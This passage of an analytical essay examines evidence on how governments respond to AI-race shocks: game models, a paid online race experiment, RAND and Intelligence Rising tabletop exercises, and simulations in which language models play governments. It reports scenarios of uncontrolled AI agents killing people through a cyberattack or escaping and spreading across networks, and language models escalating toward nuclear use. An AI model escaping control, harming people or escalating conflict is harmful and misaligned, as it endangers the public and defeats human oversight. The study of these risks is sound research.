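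China is a partial test of this prediction. American officials have talked for years about a race to dominate AI, yet the Chinese government's published plans do not show it racing to build human-level AI. Either Chinese leaders doubt that the Americans mean what they say, or they doubt that coming first would be worth much even if the Americans managed it. The game doesn't cover the second possibility, because it assumes both countries value first place more than second.

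The models also treat a state as one person with one set of beliefs. They leave out leaders who, like Eisenhower after Sputnik, race a little to reassure their own public. They also leave out people who don't make the rational choice, as players often don't when they cooperate in laboratory prisoner's dilemma games.

An analyst who knows the outcome can make almost any of these models fit it by assuming that the prize looked large if the rivals raced, or that the danger looked large if they talked. A fair test would need officials' estimates of the gap, the prize and the danger, made before the shock and revised after it. For Sputnik, the intelligence estimates provide the gap, and the 1955 warnings about prestige provide a rough idea of the prize. The public record contains no comparable estimates for R1 or Mythos.

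## Laboratory experiments and crisis exercises

Formal models describe what a rational government would do, but people may act differently. To see how people act, researchers stage a race or a crisis. In laboratory experiments, they pay volunteers to compete under fixed rules. In tabletop exercises, officials and experts play the role of a government and decide how to respond to an alarming event.

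### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited strangers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, then paired them online and told each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each pair played at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

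Players also earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When an Unsafe player faced a Safe one, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. However, the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

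Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and expected people's general taste for risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race.

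In the 10 percent version, added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But 69 percent of those players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, so the difference in choices may partly reflect who signed up. It was no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rules help explain why even a 90 percent maximum deterred so few people. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also stays Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, runs a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. A small risk was therefore well worth taking, as long as the rival did not respond.

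### Copying the rival

Players usually responded to their rivals' moves. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs and found that the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high after the rival had done so (coefficient 0.64, p = 0.001). For a player otherwise equally likely to pick either option, that would raise the chance of picking Unsafe to about 65 percent. These figures apply to players who had just played Safe and were level in the race.

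The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.30 (p = 0.048), enough to cut a 50 percent chance to about 43 percent. If the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice, the effect shrinks to 0.24 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

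Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed. Testing twenty relationships that do not exist gives a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent test. The result on race position only just passes, so it may well disappear in a new sample. The result on copying is stronger, but its coefficient fell to 0.28 (p = 0.057) in the statistical model the researchers had registered in advance. That model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so some of what looks like a reaction to the last move may be a habit the pair had already formed.

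A repeat of the experiment should state the copying prediction in advance and use a computer rival that makes Unsafe moves at random times. Any difference in the human player's next choice would then be a reaction to the move. The repeat should also include players with no rival. Everyone in the original had one, so the results cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

The experiment is better evidence about shocks from a rival's advance than about shared dangers. Each player could see the other gain half a step, but a setback hurt only the winner. A player who was far behind could therefore choose Unsafe at almost no risk, so the rules encouraged recklessness. The players also could not talk or make a deal. Strangers competing for £2 may behave differently from ministers, who have far more to lose and must answer to voters. Still, earlier contest experiments reviewed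 by Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize.

### Officials and experts play the government

RAND runs exercises on crises involving human-level AI. In late 2025 Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios over the previous year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations. In a typical session, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior American officials who must advise the president. They receive alarming news, discuss what to do, and then learn that the situation has changed. Girven says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict what will happen.

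Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. The table compares it with two RAND scenarios, Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency. Predd and colleagues reported on Two Moonshots, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues reported on Robot Insurgency in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). The account of the Intelligence Rising teams' behaviour comes from Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

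| Exercise | Alarming event | Runs | What players favoured | What tipped them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year | 6 | Some wanted to speed up, others an understanding with China | Whether they feared China or AI more |
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and its source proves to be AI agents that nobody controls | 4 | Cooperation with China, in all four runs | Who was behind the attack |
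| Intelligence Rising | Varies from game to game | 43 | Companies usually raced; governments sometimes made agreements and sometimes used force | For the use of force, a fear of falling behind |

RAND did not publish a count of votes for racing or for talks, so the Two Moonshots results cannot be expressed as percentages. The players who wanted to speed up often proposed increasing investment, loosening energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who stressed the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an agreement. All of them had read the same report about China, so the event alone did not determine their response.

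In the game Intelligence Rising, governments that thought they were losing did not always race or negotiate. They sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most powerful AI. The game's developers worry about this more than they used to. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The increase reflected the moderator's judgement rather than any action by the Chinese team. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) was still recommending an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI.

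The evidence from Intelligence Rising consists mainly of what its facilitators remember from 43 games over four years. They will notice patterns that an outsider would miss, but they also wrote the rules and may best remember the games that ended dramatically.

### One attack, three suspects

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise comes closest to testing whether people's response to an event depends on how they interpret it. In the first turn, the players knew that someone had attacked cars, drones, water and power systems across the United States and abroad, but not who. According to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, the players said an attack by China would be an act of war and Washington should forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to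 work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks.

The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Players in all four sessions then said that cooperation with China would be vital and that the two governments should set up a private channel for such emergencies in advance. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, although nothing suggests that the exercise influenced them.

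This is good evidence that players thought the culprit mattered, but weaker evidence of what they would have done. Every group learned that AI agents were to blame, so none had to decide whether to go to war after learning that China was responsible. Even after learning that the danger was shared, players wanted ways to deter China and others from exploiting the crisis. There were also only four sessions, so the result could be due to chance. If only half of all such groups would favour cooperation, four out of four would still do so one time in sixteen.

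The choice of players matters too. Of the 50 people in the four sessions, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and 17 were current or former officials. RAND invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and they probably took the idea of a rogue AI more seriously than an average cabinet would. Nobody played China, so the Americans could propose cooperation without finding out whether Beijing would accept it. The designers also settled who the attacker was after a week. Real governments might argue about that for months, as Americans argued over the meaning of Castle Bravo.

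Comparing Robot Insurgency with Two Moonshots does not solve the problem. Players united behind cooperation when AI escaped control and split when China announced a programme, as expected if the type of shock matters. But people had died in only one scenario, China was among the possible victims in only one, and the players were different. RAND ran more sessions of a scenario about the accidental release of an AI-made virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of them, with 119 participants. People in the same room influence one another, so the sample is closer to ten groups than to 119 independent people.

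*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. They dealt first with an AI-enabled cyber crisis and then with the appearance of a rival open-weight model. Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, held a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI in the spring of 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommended that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. These exercises can show officials where their plans are weak, but they were not designed to compare responses to different kinds of shock.

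### Language models as governments

Researchers have also had AI systems play the governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models, all from 2023 or earlier, play eight invented countries. The models tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. In a newer test described in War on the Rocks, models playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after the testers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons.

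The two tests used different models and different rules, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results. Researchers can easily have language models play a scenario hundreds of times, change one sentence of the opening, and compare the outcomes. But officials might respond differently from the models.

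### The exercise nobody has published

None of these exercises varied only the framing of the event. To do so, designers could tell all groups except a control group that a Chinese laboratory has built a model far better than any American one. Some of these groups, chosen at random, would also read that the laboratory fully controls the model and that China's armed forces are adopting it. The others would read that the model has escaped and is spreading through computers in both countries. The control group would receive a routine briefing, to show how many players wanted to race or negotiate even without the news.

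Before any discussion, each player would privately write down an estimate of the gap between the two countries, the value of coming first and the danger to both, which are the beliefs that the formal models depend on. Players would then choose from a fixed list of measures, including more spending, stricter chip controls and an offer of talks, and repeat their estimates at the end. A second team should play the Chinese government, ideally with people who have worked for it, and be free to refuse an American offer. People who do not know which version a group received should judge whether its decisions amount to racing, negotiating or both.

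The main obstacle is the number of groups needed. If half the groups in one version offered talks and nine in ten did in the other, researchers would need about twenty groups per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Adding a control group brings the total to sixty sessions, only slightly more than the 52 that RAND ran in one year. RAND spread those sessions over nine scenarios, which helps prepare officials for many kinds of crisis but leaves too few runs of any one scenario to test the effect of a shock.
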